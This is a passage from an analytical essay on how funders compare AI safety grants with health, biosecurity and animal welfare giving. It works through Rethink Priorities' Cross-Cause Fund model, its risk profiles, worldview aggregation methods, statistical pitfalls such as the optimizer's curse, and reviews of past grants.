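The exact date is only a rough guide, because Cotra's figure was conservative for pandemic research and the health bar has changed over time. But the same conversion is useful for assessing a current grant. At $1.6 billion per basis point, a project has to reduce risk by at least 0.625 basis points per $1 billion to meet the health bar for people alive today. The survey estimates that Clatterbuck reported range from 0.1 to 10, so some AI safety projects would pass even with no weight on future generations, while others would fail.

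Tiers and scores do not allow this conversion. A tier 4 grant is better than a tier 5 grant, but neither tier corresponds to any number of basis points or life-years. Coefficient Giving can use tiers or scores to compare two AI grants, or an AI grant with a biosecurity grant if the same people rank both. To decide whether its worst AI grant does more good than its worst malaria grant, it would have to estimate the value of at least one grant near the AI bar in units that the health staff also use.

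Even with a perfect conversion, a funder would not know which bar to change. Open Philanthropy set its 2023 bar on the assumption that catastrophic-risk work would get 30% to 50% of its money. If it had assumed 70%, the bar would have been lower and more past grants would have passed. A cause may therefore have a low bar only because it received a large share of the budget, so using the low bar as evidence that the cause deserves that share is circular.

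## How the Cross-Cause Fund combines risk attitudes and moral views

The Cross-Cause Fund, which Rethink Priorities launched on 20 May 2026, ranks AI work against malaria work. To run the fund's Cross-Cause Model, staff had to put numbers on how much different benefits are worth, how to treat unlikely outcomes and how much future people count.

The model divides money among eight funds. GiveWell's All Grants Fund and the Lead Exposure Action Fund (LEAF) work on global health. The EA Animal Welfare Fund and two funds run by the Navigation Fund work on animal welfare. Longview's Frontier AI Fund and Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund work on catastrophic risks, as does Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity.

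Readers of the May announcement put animal welfare's share at 46%, with 13% of all the money going to the EA Animal Welfare Fund. Rethink Priorities posts the current split on the fund's home page and revises it as the model changes. In November, Rethink Priorities still described the animal share as relatively large. It is less confident in the split between AI, biosecurity and nuclear work than in the rest of the allocation, because nobody knows how much of the extinction risk comes from each.

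The recommended split assumes a budget of $200 million, which the model allocates in $2 million steps. The first distribution, which Webster puts at more than $700,000, was less than half of one step. Rethink Priorities defends the assumption by treating each gift as part of a "megadonor" budget, whose later dollars have to go to different places from its first. That makes sense if the rest of the $200 million arrives. Otherwise, some of the money goes to funds that become the best choice only after others have received millions.

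### What has changed since March

Rethink Priorities published a worked example based on data from 31 March 2026. It has since revised the model, so the example's scores illustrate how the model works but not its current recommendations.

| | March walkthrough | May launch | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation methods | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Size of each step | $10 million | $2 million | $2 million |
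| Benefit with a weight of 1 | One year of human life | One year of human life | One human year lived with disability |
| Settings for each kind of animal | One weight | One weight | The probability that it matters morally, and its weight if it does |
| Distrust of extreme results | Part of the risk profile | Part of the risk profile | A separate setting |

According to one commenter, the default inputs for the 14 worldviews in the launch version gave 60% credence to consequentialism, the view that only the results of an action matter. The model needs a single score for every option, so it represents other theories, such as deontology (ethics based on duties), only by proxies for what they would recommend. The commenter's preferred theory, which is based on several basic duties, was missing.

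### How the model scores a fund

Staff first estimate what more money would achieve at each fund, in that fund's own units. In the launch version, the results for each effect filled a grid of six time periods by eight risk profiles. Each worldview picks out one risk profile, discounts the later periods and applies its moral weights:

score for one effect = moral weight × Σ (value in period × discount for period)

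Rethink Priorities' walkthrough starts with the same human-focused worldview as the earlier comparison of GiveWell and the AI fund. It takes averages at face value and gives a weight of 1 to a year of life saved, 0.8 to a year of disability averted and 0.3 to doubling one person's income for a year. GiveWell's first effect is life-years saved:

1 × (11,706 × 1 + 910 × 0.95 + 325 × 0.85 + 65 × 0.7) = 12,892.25

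The walkthrough gives 12,895. Rounding does not quite explain the gap, but the gap is too small to matter. With its other effects included, GiveWell's total is 20,024.

Sentinel Bio scores 1.12 × 10³¹ under the same worldview, more than 10²⁶ times as much.

### Allocating the money in steps

A fund's score falls with each step of money it receives, so the split depends on the size of the budget. The walkthrough's donor gives all of a $10 million budget to Sentinel Bio. If the budget is $100 million, the first $10 million lowers Sentinel Bio's score below that of the nuclear fund, which started only 1% behind. The two funds then mostly take turns receiving money, and Sentinel Bio ends with $60 million and the nuclear fund with $40 million.

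The AI fund gets nothing because it starts with about a tenth of Sentinel Bio's score. Under this worldview, GiveWell scores so much lower than the catastrophic-risk funds that ordinary diminishing returns would never be enough to shift money to it. It would get money only once those funds could use no more.

The model also treats all diminishing returns alike. If an AI policy fund receives too much money, its weakest grants might achieve nothing, or might pay for clumsy campaigns that turn politicians against regulation. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that donors with different attitudes to risk would treat these cases differently, but the model lowers the fund's score in both.

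### Distrusting the most optimistic results

Some donors doubt that the most extreme results in a simulation mean much. For them, the walkthrough offers an "upside-skeptical" profile, which sorts a fund's simulated results from worst to best and discounts the best ones. Results up to the 97.5th percentile count in full. Between there and the 99.9th percentile, a result at percentile *p* has the weight:

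weight = e^(−(ln 100 ÷ 1.5) × (p − 97.5))

| Percentile of the result | Weight |
|---|---|
| 97.5 or below | 100% |
| 98 | 22% |
| 98.5 | 5% |
| 99 | 1% |
| Above 99.9 | 0 |

The model then divides by the average weight, about 0.98, so that a fund with the same result in every run keeps its score.

This rule sharply reduces the value of projects with a small chance of success. Suppose two projects each produce 1,000 units of benefit if they work and nothing if they fail. A project with a 5% chance of success has an expected value of 50 units, which the profile reduces to about 29. A project with a 2% chance has an expected value of 20, which falls to about 0.7. The adjustment therefore increases the ratio between the two projects' values from 2.5 to about 40.

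In the walkthrough, the profile reverses the ranking of the funds:

| Fund | Risk-neutral score | Upside-skeptical score |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Nuclear fund | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| AI fund | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |
| LEAF | 18,689 | 16,994 |

GiveWell's score falls by about 1% and LEAF's by about 9%, while the scores of all three catastrophic-risk funds fall far below zero. A donor with this profile gives the whole $10 million to GiveWell.

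The scores turn negative because the profile discounts rare successes but counts rare disasters in full. The walkthrough's explanation, that the model now treats the most likely outcome as slightly harmful, is misleading because the score is still an average and the most likely outcome of such a grant may well be no effect.

For example, the default AI megaproject in the older CCM had an expected effect of about +1.6% of the full benefit. Under the upside-skeptical profile, if successes and backfires are treated as fixed amounts, the figure is about −0.2%, because most of the successes fall in the part of the distribution that the profile leaves out.

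There is a case for treating gains and losses differently, because people who work on a cause probably overestimate its benefits more often than its harms. But a donor who distrusts all extreme results should discount both ends of the distribution. A commenter on the launch post described such a rule while discussing how farming affects invertebrates. Discounting both ends would give the catastrophic-risk funds very different scores from those in the right-hand column.

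The scores also depend on starting the discount at the 97.5th percentile. If it started at the 95th percentile and grew at the same rate, the project with a 5% chance of success would score about 3.4 instead of 29. Rethink Priorities describes the threshold as a judgement call and says a different one would have changed its results.

### Why the AI fund scores so badly

Comparing the AI fund's two scores, which the walkthrough does not do, gives a rough idea of how much harm the fund's simulations contain. The upside-skeptical score leaves out nearly all of the best 2.5% of results. The AI fund averages about −2.7 × 10³¹ without those results and +1.1 × 10³⁰ with them, so they add about 2.8 × 10³¹, and the rest of the distribution cancels about 96% of that. For Sentinel Bio, the rest of the distribution cancels only about 4% of what the best results add.

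The AI fund's risk-neutral score is therefore a small difference between two very large numbers. If the net loss outside the best results were 5% larger, the score would be negative. If it were 40% smaller, the fund would score higher than Sentinel Bio. Nobody can estimate the harm done by AI safety grants that accurately, so the March data gives little reason to prefer biosecurity to AI safety.

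### Two ways to be averse to risk

The November version has separate settings for distrusting an estimate and for believing it but disliking the gamble. A donor can also dislike different things about a gamble.

Two donors who both describe themselves as cautious could give to different causes. Suppose an AI safety grant lowers the chance of extinction from 10% to 9.99%. A donor who wants above all to avoid the worst outcomes for the world should like the grant, because it makes extinction less likely. A donor who wants to be confident of making a difference should dislike it, because there is a 99.99% chance that it changes nothing.

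Rethink Priorities (2023) tested the second attitude, aversion to making no difference or doing harm, on Duffy's hypothetical projects to reduce existential risk. If a project had a 45% chance of raising the risk, given that it had any effect, even slight aversion made it worse than doing nothing. If that chance was 10%, the project could stay worthwhile under slight to moderate aversion, but it usually lost any large advantage over malaria nets.

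Projects scored higher when the analysis gave them credit for lowering the probability of a catastrophe, whether or not one would have happened. Reliable projects then kept a high value even for a cautious donor. This seems a more sensible way to judge a grant, since a good fire regulation is worth having even in a building that never burns. But it still requires confidence that the grant lowers the risk, and the AI fund's March scores suggest that the modellers had little confidence that it did.

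### Splitting the money or averaging the scores

Many donors are unsure which attitude to risk is right. The walkthrough uses a budget of $10 million and assigns 80% credence to the upside-skeptical worldview and 20% to the risk-neutral one.

One method splits the budget in proportion to the credence in each worldview. GiveWell gets $8 million because it scores best under the upside-skeptical worldview, and Sentinel Bio gets $2 million because it scores best under the risk-neutral worldview. The scores affect the split only by determining which fund comes first under each worldview.

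Another method, called Maximize Expected Choiceworthiness, averages each fund's scores, weighted by credence, and gives the money to the fund with the highest average:

Sentinel Bio: 0.2 × 1.12 × 10³¹ + 0.8 × (−5.18 × 10²⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10³⁰

GiveWell: 0.2 × 20,024 + 0.8 × 19,796 ≈ 19,842

Sentinel Bio gets the whole $10 million, although the donor gives 80% credence to a worldview in which funding it does enormous harm.

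The walkthrough stops there, but its scores also show how much credence the risk-neutral worldview needs. A fund's average is zero when:

credence = −(upside-skeptical score) ÷ (risk-neutral score − upside-skeptical score)

By this calculation, which is not Rethink Priorities' own, Sentinel Bio's average is above zero when the credence exceeds about 4.4%, while the AI fund's average is above zero only when it exceeds about 96%.

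| Credence in the risk-neutral worldview | Splitting by credence | Averaging the scores |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | GiveWell $9.6M, Sentinel Bio $0.4M | GiveWell $10M |
| 5% | GiveWell $9.5M, Sentinel Bio $0.5M | Sentinel Bio $10M |
| 20% | GiveWell $8M, Sentinel Bio $2M | Sentinel Bio $10M |
| 97% | GiveWell $0.3M, Sentinel Bio $9.7M | Sentinel Bio $10M |

With averaging, a change of one percentage point in credence can move the entire $10 million budget, and few people know their own credences that precisely. If the budget is split in proportion to credence, the same change moves only $100,000. Even someone completely confident in the risk-neutral worldview would give the AI fund nothing, because Sentinel Bio still scores ten times as high as the AI fund.

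Averaging also assumes that a score of 1 means the same under every worldview. That is reasonable here, since both worldviews measure value in years of human life and differ only in their treatment of risk. It is much harder to defend when worldviews differ on what is valuable. The advantage of averaging is that it accounts for how much is at stake, whereas splitting gives a worldview the same share of the money whether two funds differ hugely or hardly at all by its standards.

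### Bargaining between worldviews

Rethink Priorities favours bargaining methods, which treat the worldviews as delegates in a parliament who have to agree on a budget. The best-known comes from the mathematician John Nash. It looks for the allocation with the highest product of gains, each compared with what happens if talks fail:

(gain under worldview 1)^(credence in 1) × (gain under worldview 2)^(credence in 2)

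Enormous numbers alone don't give a worldview more influence, because multiplying all its scores by a trillion multiplies every product by the same factor and leaves the best allocation unchanged.

Bargaining can also produce compromises that splitting the budget misses. Suppose two worldviews have equal credence and there is $10 million to spend. For each worldview, there is a fund that produces 10 units of good per $1 million by that worldview's standards and nothing by the other's. A third fund produces 7 units per $1 million by both. Splitting the budget gives $5 million to each of the first two funds, for a gain of 50 units under each worldview, while bargaining gives all $10 million to the third, for a gain of 70 under each.

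The result depends on what happens if the talks fail. In the walkthrough's 80/20 case, any meaningful sum for Sentinel Bio is a disaster by upside-skeptical standards. If failure means that nobody gives anything, the upside-skeptical delegate can veto the biosecurity grant, and practically all the money goes to GiveWell. If failure means that each delegate spends its own share, neither can gain from a deal, and the split stays at $8 million and $2 million.

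Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, a guide to these rules, also covers voting and "My Favorite Theory", which follows the worldview with the highest credence. The table compares the methods for the same donor. The first two rows come from the walkthrough, and the rest from applying the rules to the walkthrough's scores.

| Method | GiveWell | Sentinel Bio |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting by credence | $8M | $2M |
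| Averaging the scores | $0 | $10M |
| My Favorite Theory | $10M | $0 |
| Nash bargaining, if failure means no grants | almost $10M | almost $0 |
| Nash bargaining, if failure means separate spending | $8M | $2M |

Because philosophers don't agree on a method, the model runs several and averages their allocations, weighted by the staff's confidence in each. With equal confidence in the first three methods, the donor would give $6 million to GiveWell and $4 million to Sentinel Bio. Averaging limits a method that favors huge scores to its share of the budget. Rethink Priorities advises against giving any single method more than 50% of the weight.

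Averaging the methods' allocations is a practical safeguard, but it doesn't settle the disagreement over which method to use, because averaging is itself a method that splits the money by credence. Staff confidence in abstract rules can then move as much money as evidence about the funds. The organisation's earlier *Moral Parliament Tool* also showed that the choice of method and the assumptions about the projects could each change the results a great deal.

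### How much animals count

The walkthrough's last case divides $100 million among three groups of worldviews. A human-focused, risk-neutral group has 45% of the credence, an animal welfare group has 40%, and a human-focused, upside-skeptical group has 15%. When the money is split by credence, animal welfare gets $40 million, Sentinel Bio $27 million, nuclear work $18 million and GiveWell $15 million. The AI fund gets nothing, as in every other case in the walkthrough.

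The animal welfare group weights a year of suffering at 0.4 for a chicken, 0.3 for a fish, 0.1 for a shrimp and 0.05 for other invertebrates. Under this method, halving all the weights would not change the $40 million as long as an animal fund still scored best. The weights matter much more under averaging, or if they fall so far that another cause scores best.

The 2023 analysis estimated the healthy years gained per $1,000, converting averted animal suffering into human terms.

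| Project | Higher animal weights | Lower animal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing ammonia on shrimp farms (hypothetical) | 1,471 | 18.5 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 1,132 | 73 |
| Stunning shrimp before slaughter | 38 | 0.5 |
| Malaria nets | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| Removing 0.2 basis points of existential risk per $1 billion | 13 | 13 |
| Removing 3.2 basis points of existential risk per $1 billion | 374 | 374 |

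The hen campaigns beat malaria nets under both sets of weights, so a donor can value a hen at a few hundredths of a human and still prefer the campaigns. The shrimp projects are much more sensitive to the weights. The ammonia project is 77 times as good as nets under one set and slightly worse than nets under the other. The weights also determine whether the hen campaigns rank above or below the better of the two existential risk projects.

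Vasco Grilo, a frequent commenter on the model, objected to the options in Donor Compass, the public quiz that runs the model on a user's own assumptions. Users could choose "only humans matter", which gives animals no weight, or options that valued a shrimp at 0.1% of a human or more. He thought many reasonable views lay between zero and 0.1%. For example, a shrimp has about a millionth as many neurons as a human, so weighting by neuron count would value a shrimp at a thousandth of the quiz's lowest nonzero option.

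Marcus Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, agreed that more low options could be useful. He said the quiz was deliberately simple and that people with detailed views should use the advanced mode. Another user found that mode hard to follow because it was close to a raw spreadsheet and did not explain its technical terms. The user also complained that the quiz did not show how the answers led to the result. Rethink Priorities advises most donors on its *Donor Compass* page to use the default allocation, so the staff's choice of weights matters more.

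The November version has separate settings for whether an animal matters and how much. If a chicken certainly suffers half as much as a human would, helping it is a sure gain. If it has a 50% chance of suffering as much as a human and a 50% chance of feeling nothing, the expected suffering is the same, but the help may achieve nothing. The model can now apply a donor's risk aversion to this uncertainty, as it already did to the chance that an AI grant might not work.

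### Who chose the inputs

Nick Laing, another commenter, worried more about the people choosing the inputs than about any single input, because a model like this requires perhaps hundreds of subjective decisions. He asked Claude to rank the researchers' past interests and concluded that half had been strong advocates for animal welfare, while none had a special interest in global health. He also pointed out that the organisation's chief executive had been a manager of the EA Animal Welfare Fund, which the model recommends.

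In Rethink Priorities' replies, Davis said he didn't consider any effective altruist organisation unbiased on this question, including his own. But he said Laing's list of people was wrong. The project's leader had started out in global health research, and Davis had chosen some of the inputs that could be biased, such as the aggregation methods. He had also heard complaints of bias from supporters of all three causes. He asked critics to point to specific inputs that were wrong.

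Laing's mistake was understandable, since Rethink Priorities says it drew most of the project team from two research groups, including the one he looked up. Davis is right that a wrong input is better evidence of bias than a researcher's biography. But few donors have time to check hundreds of inputs. An outside team with different views could expose a consistent bias more easily than individual commenters could, but no other group has published a comparable model.

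### Average costs in place of marginal ones

Grilo found that the model's data for cage-free campaigns came largely from the average results of past spending, although the launch announcement said that the model used marginal cost-effectiveness. Duffy, who also works on this model, explained the cage-free estimate in comments on Rethink Priorities' report on the first distribution.

Duffy combined two estimates of how many hens The Humane League, a charity that campaigns against cages, helps per dollar. Animal Charity Evaluators estimated that it had helped 2 to 44 hens per dollar in 2025. The charity itself reported 2 hens per dollar for 2015 to 2024. Duffy thought this second figure left out the effect of making reforms happen sooner, so she multiplied it by 6 to 15. She then cut the result by 70% to allow for diminishing returns, which left 3.6 to 9 hens per dollar. She gave the two estimates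 equal weight and arrived at an overall figure of 10 hens per dollar.

Grilo replied that the evaluator's estimate should also be lower for new money, though by less than 70%. The model's distribution for that estimate has a mean of 14. Halving that mean would reduce the overall figure from 10 to about 7, and even a 70% cut would reduce the figure only to about 5. Duffy agreed that marginal figures would be better but said that average ones were the best available and that other factors mattered more to the fund's allocation.

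She is probably right about that. The choice between the two sets of animal weights in the 2023 analysis changes the value of hen campaigns by a factor of 15. But an error of this kind favours funds with impressive histories over funds with good uses for new money, and the model's diminishing returns curve can't correct for it if the curve starts too high. The exchange also led Duffy to check her work, and she found and corrected a misprint in the published range.

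### Why AI work does not receive everything

Some donors wonder why the fund doesn't give everything to AI safety, since preventing extinction can score 10²⁶ times as high as GiveWell's work. Rethink Priorities answers that many AI projects are speculative, that health programmes help people who are suffering now, and that even a little risk aversion or doubt about the far future makes a mixed portfolio more reasonable.

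These reasons explain why some worldviews favour GiveWell, but the AI fund does poorly in the March data for a different reason. Its simulations contain much more harm than those for biosecurity and nuclear work, which are also speculative, so it loses to both even under a worldview that is risk-neutral and counts the far future.

The fund's mixed portfolio comes mainly from dividing credence among worldviews that disagree, and to a lesser extent from diminishing returns. Risk aversion alone doesn't produce a mixture. In the walkthrough, changing the risk profile moves the whole $10 million from Sentinel Bio to GiveWell. A donor who is confident in a single worldview and has a modest sum to give has little reason to copy the fund's split.

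The better argument for the fund is that such confidence is hard to justify. The AI fund could be first or last among the catastrophic-risk funds depending on an estimate of backfire that nobody can check, and the preference for GiveWell depends on where a percentile threshold is set. Spreading the money limits the loss if one of these choices is wrong. It also means that, under any given worldview, a good part of the money goes to causes that rank far below the top one.

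### The missing sensitivity analysis

Donors could judge the allocation better if they knew which inputs affect it most. In May, Rethink Priorities staff said they would soon publish a detailed sensitivity analysis, which changes the inputs one at a time and records how much the results change. In November, the organization was still preparing it and told readers to "check back soon". In the same list of answers, it says it already uses sensitivity analyses to guard against overconfidence.

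The organisation has named the weights for invertebrates, the division of extinction risk among causes and the credences in moral theories as some of the inputs that matter. An analysis for donors interested in AI would need to show at least how the allocation changes with the AI fund's chance of backfire, the percentile threshold and the confidence in each aggregation method. Changing one input at a time may not be enough, since a lower backfire estimate would help the AI fund far more under averaging than under a method based only on which fund ranks first.

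Rethink Priorities argues that improving the model is worth the cost, because even a 0.001% improvement in how donors spend hundreds of millions of dollars could justify $1 million of modelling. The arithmetic is wrong, since 0.001% of $200 million is $2,000. The improvement would have to be 0.5%, which is still modest when causes may differ in cost-effectiveness by factors of ten or more. At the size of the first distribution, though, a better split would have to more than double the good the money did to be worth $1 million.

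## Statistical errors and checks against results

A sensitivity analysis can show which inputs matter most, but it won't find every fault in a cost-effectiveness model. A simulation may have too few runs to give a reliable average, treat related inputs as unrelated, or leave out an important effect. And a donor who picks the grant with the highest estimate will usually pick one whose estimate is too high.

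### Averages that depend on a few runs

When users of the CCM allow a long future, its average for existential risk projects swings between positive and negative at 150,000 runs and settles only after billions. An invented project shows why. It has a two in a million chance of preventing extinction and a one in a million chance of causing it, and extinction would cost a billion life-years. Its expected value is:

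(0.000002 − 0.000001) × 1 billion = 1,000 life-years

In a simulation of 150,000 runs, the project prevents extinction 0.3 times on average and causes it 0.15 times. Most simulations therefore contain neither event, and in the rest a single run usually determines the result.

| What happens in 150,000 runs | How often | Usual average |
|---|---|---|
| More successes than backfires | 22.8% | about +6,700 life-years |
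| Equal numbers, usually none of either | 66.7% | 0 |
| More backfires than successes | 10.5% | about −6,700 life-years |

None of these averages is close to 1,000. The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so reducing it to about 10% of the true value takes roughly 300 million runs. The CCM needs even more because the size of the future also varies enormously from run to run.

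A modeller who wants only the average can get 1,000 by multiplying by the two probabilities, as in the formula above, instead of drawing successes and failures at random.

Running a model more times also can't correct its inputs. Rethink Priorities found that even for less speculative projects, rare combinations of extreme inputs accounted for much of the expected value, and some of those results were too extreme to fit on its charts. Suppose an input has a 99.9% chance of being 1 and a 0.1% chance of being 10,000. Its average is about 11. Lowering the chance of 10,000 to 0.01% reduces the average to about 2, and removing that value entirely reduces it to 1. A billion runs would give a precise answer for any of these versions, but few people could say which one describes their beliefs.

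### Inputs that move together

The CCM draws each input independently. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of lowering the risk of extinction and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. Humanity has a 10% chance of a large future, worth 1,000 units, and a 90% chance of a small one, worth 1 unit. The table gives the probability of each combination, first if the project's success is independent of the size of the future, and then if backfires are more common where the future would have been large.

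| | Large future | Small future | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project helps | 6% unrelated, 4% linked | 54% unrelated, 56% linked | 60% |
| Project backfires | 4% unrelated, 6% linked | 36% unrelated, 34% linked | 40% |
| Total | 10% | 90% | 100% |

For a given change in risk, the project's relative value is:

Unrelated: (0.06 − 0.04) × 1,000 + (0.54 − 0.36) × 1 = +20.18

Linked: (0.04 − 0.06) × 1,000 + (0.56 − 0.34) × 1 = −19.78

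Moving two percentage points of probability into the worst cell turns a good project into a harmful one. The totals stay the same, so checking each input separately would not reveal the change.

The result is harder to reverse under the CCM's own defaults, which make a backfire only 30% as harmful as a success is helpful. The chance of backfire in large futures would have to rise from 30% to about 77% before the expected value in those futures turned negative. Such a strong link between the size of the future and the chance of backfire seems unlikely, though a weaker one could still remove most of the project's value.

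Causes that look unrelated can also be linked. In an example from Rethink Priorities, the reasons for giving shrimp a high moral weight might also suggest that digital minds are possible. Future populations could then be far larger, so the value of work on AI risk would change along with the value of shrimp welfare.

A modeller could include such links by drawing an AI scenario first and then drawing the other inputs from distributions that fit it. Fast AI progress might mean quicker settlement of space, less time for safety research and a higher chance that a rushed policy backfires. But this requires a separate estimate of the chance of backfire for every scenario, and nobody has good evidence for even one. Rethink Priorities derives a few inputs from others and otherwise assumes independence, which it says may be the best available choice when nobody has proposed a particular link. A donor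 should still test a few possible links if they could change whether a project's estimated effect is positive or negative.

### Choosing the highest estimate

Suppose ten AI safety projects each remove exactly 2 basis points of risk per $1 billion, and a modeller estimates each with a typical error of 2 basis points. On average, the highest of the ten estimates will be about 5. With a hundred projects, it will be about 7. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest one probably has a large upward error. Statisticians call this overestimation the optimizer's curse.

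The optimizer's curse also affects grantmakers who avoid numbers. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) points out that a funder who compares groups informally still has uncertain impressions and still looks for the best group. The problem also arises when many people assess the same project and any one of them can fund it, because the most optimistic assessor then makes the decision.

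The usual correction pulls each estimate towards what the modeller would have expected beforehand, and pulls vague estimates further than precise ones. If both the prior beliefs and the errors follow a normal distribution, then:

adjusted estimate = prior mean + weight × (estimate − prior mean)

weight = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)

Bernard's discount for distant effects uses the same weight. Suppose the modeller believes AI safety projects remove an average of 2 basis points per $1 billion, with a standard deviation of 2.

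| | Precise estimate | Vague estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 6 | 20 |
| Standard deviation of the error | 1 | 10 |
| Weight on the estimate | 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8 | 4 ÷ (4 + 100) ≈ 0.04 |
| Adjusted estimate | 5.2 | 2.7 |

The vague estimate was more than three times as high as the precise one, but the precise one is higher after the adjustment. If the prior and the error sizes are right, the project with the highest adjusted estimate will no longer fall short of that estimate on average. Cutting every estimate by 90% would not have this effect, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

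### Karnofsky's argument and the replies

Holden Karnofsky made the best-known case for this adjustment in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He compared a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second more. A beer-rating site he described adjusts for the number of reviews by giving every beer ten imaginary ones at the site's average of 3.66. The same rule would rate the restaurants about 3.97 and 4.70.

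Karnofsky argued that donors who rank charities by rough expected values make the same mistake as someone who picks a restaurant with a few perfect reviews over one with many slightly lower reviews. He argued that they also reward secrecy, since a charity that publishes nothing can keep a high theoretical estimate while one that publishes details of its work usually can't. In his experience, the more GiveWell examined a cost-effectiveness estimate, the more unwarranted optimism it found. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* reports major problems in one of the most prominent sets of estimates for aid programmes, a field with far better data than AI safety.

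The formula has a striking consequence for extreme claims. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and somebody claims that an action is worth X, with an error that is also about X. The adjusted value is:

X ÷ (X² + 1)

Under the adjustment Karnofsky used, a claim of 1 becomes 0.5, a claim of 10 becomes about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 becomes 0.001. Bigger claims count for less because their errors grow with them. Karnofsky used it against the argument that even a 0.01% chance of being right justifies a grant if the payoff is large enough. He thought such seemingly cautious discounts were often much too small.

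Toby Ord of Giving What We Can agreed in the comments that donors should adjust rough estimates, but said Karnofsky had mixed up the question of whether to maximise expected value with the question of how to calculate it. Ord also thought normal and log-normal priors were wrong for extreme cases. Dario Amodei, who had worked out the formula for Karnofsky and later co-founded Anthropic, took the argument as a practical one, saying that maximising expected value could be the right goal even if writing down probabilities and payoffs was often a poor way to reach it.

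Another commenter, David Barry, showed how much depends on the prior. He took a published estimate of $100 per life saved for one kind of health charity and assumed it described a charity in the top 5%. A typical charity of that kind would then save a life for about $4,500 if the cost-effectiveness of most such charities varies by a factor of 10,000, but for about $260 if it varies by a factor of 10.

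The forum post *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* objects that Karnofsky's examples assume an extraordinarily confident prior. Under a normal prior, a value ten standard deviations above the mean is about 10²² times less likely than the mean, so the prior almost rules out such a value before anyone looks at the evidence. With a log-normal prior, rare high values contribute much more to the average, and the Bayesian adjustment is weaker.

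The post tests such priors against asteroid surveys. If an extinction-level impact has a one in a million chance of happening in a century and the population is ten billion, ruling it out saves an expected 10,000 lives among people already living. At a cost of about $100 million, that is $10,000 per life, before counting the value of humanity's future. If that future is worth much more than the people alive today, the surveys had the sort of return that a very sceptical prior treats as impossible.

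The post also warns against counting doubts twice. The formula assumes an unadjusted estimate, but careful modellers have often adjusted theirs already. The CCM's default inputs for AI projects, for instance, already reflect its creators' doubts about what money can achieve, so a donor who shrinks the result for the same reason would penalise the project twice.

In a reply to *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, Karnofsky said that he agreed with the title and always had. In his view, the possibility of an enormous benefit neither disqualifies a charity nor shows that it is a good one.

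The replies show that shrinkage alone doesn't rule out AI safety work, but they don't justify the astronomical estimates. The size of the correction depends on how common extreme returns are, and too few AI safety grants have been measured to establish that. Surveys of researchers can't supply an independent prior for estimates that come from the same researchers. Shrinkage is more useful for comparing AI safety grants with one another, because a funder can often tell which estimate has better support.

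Some donors also dislike vague estimates because of ambiguity aversion, which Rethink Priorities describes as a preference for bets with well-known odds. If two grants had the same adjusted estimate, these donors would still prefer the one with stronger evidence.

### Effects left out of the model

Modellers often respond to doubt by widening their distributions. This helps if the true value lies further out than they thought, but not if the model omits something.

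Suppose a model counts only a grant's benefits, with a median risk reduction of 2 basis points and a 90% range of 1 to 4. If the distribution is log-normal, the mean is about 2.2. If the modeller becomes less confident and widens the range to between 0.2 and 20, the median stays at 2 but the mean rises to about 5.3, so the grant looks better only because the modeller is less certain. If the grant also adds 4 basis points of risk by speeding up dangerous AI development, its true average effect under the original range is a net increase in risk of about 1.8 basis points. Widening the distribution can't reveal this because the model has no term for harm.

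Grants to measure AI capabilities may have this problem. In the forum post *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?*, defun (2024) objected that Open Philanthropy had funded benchmarks for AI agents at the universities of professors who were building agents. One grant gave Princeton University $1,045,620 for a software engineering benchmark. Such a test can warn governments about what AI agents can do, but it also gives developers a target to train for. A model of the grant needs to include both effects, and the harmful one could be larger.

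Policy grants can affect one another. For example, nine AI policy campaigns might each be worth 1 unit, while a tenth is worth 0.3 units by itself but has a 5% chance of discrediting the other nine and wiping out their value. The expected damage is 0.45 units, so funding the tenth does harm in expectation, even though a model that scores each campaign separately would show a benefit.

Other funders' reactions can raise or lower the value of a grant. Timaeus, an AI safety research group, received $143,000 in early funding through Manifund in 2023 and later merged into Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. The early grant may have helped to attract far more money. But FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* concludes that the large grant now greatly reduces what another small donation to the same researchers would achieve. A model with one fixed cost-effectiveness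 figure for Timaeus would therefore be wrong either for 2023 or for the period after the large grant.

Rethink Priorities tries to limit the problem in its Cross-Cause Fund by choosing funds that stay in touch with other grantmakers in their fields. That may reduce duplicated grants, but it doesn't cover governments, companies or donors who aren't in touch with those funds.

Omissions can also affect how modellers value success. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad criticises calculations that ignore background risk, the danger that something else destroys humanity later. Including background risk in the earlier thousand-year example more than halved the value of a basis point. Widening the ranges for the original inputs would not have produced that correction.

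A modeller could average several models with different structures, but would have to choose their weights and could not include models that nobody has thought of. Some people instead express all their doubts as a single adjusted probability. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* finds this unsatisfactory because a well-supported estimate and a shaky one can get the same probability and so lead to the same decision, although the shaky one should make a donor more hesitant.

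### What past grants can show

Suppose a grant lowers the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9.99%, which raises the chance of survival from 90% to 90.01%. If humanity survives, an observer should raise the odds that the grant worked by a factor of only 1.0001. Reviewers therefore look at nearer-term results, such as whether a grantee published anything.

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) reviewed 23 grants from two rounds, at least two years after the fund made them. He left out five more because of conflicts of interest.

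| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As good as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

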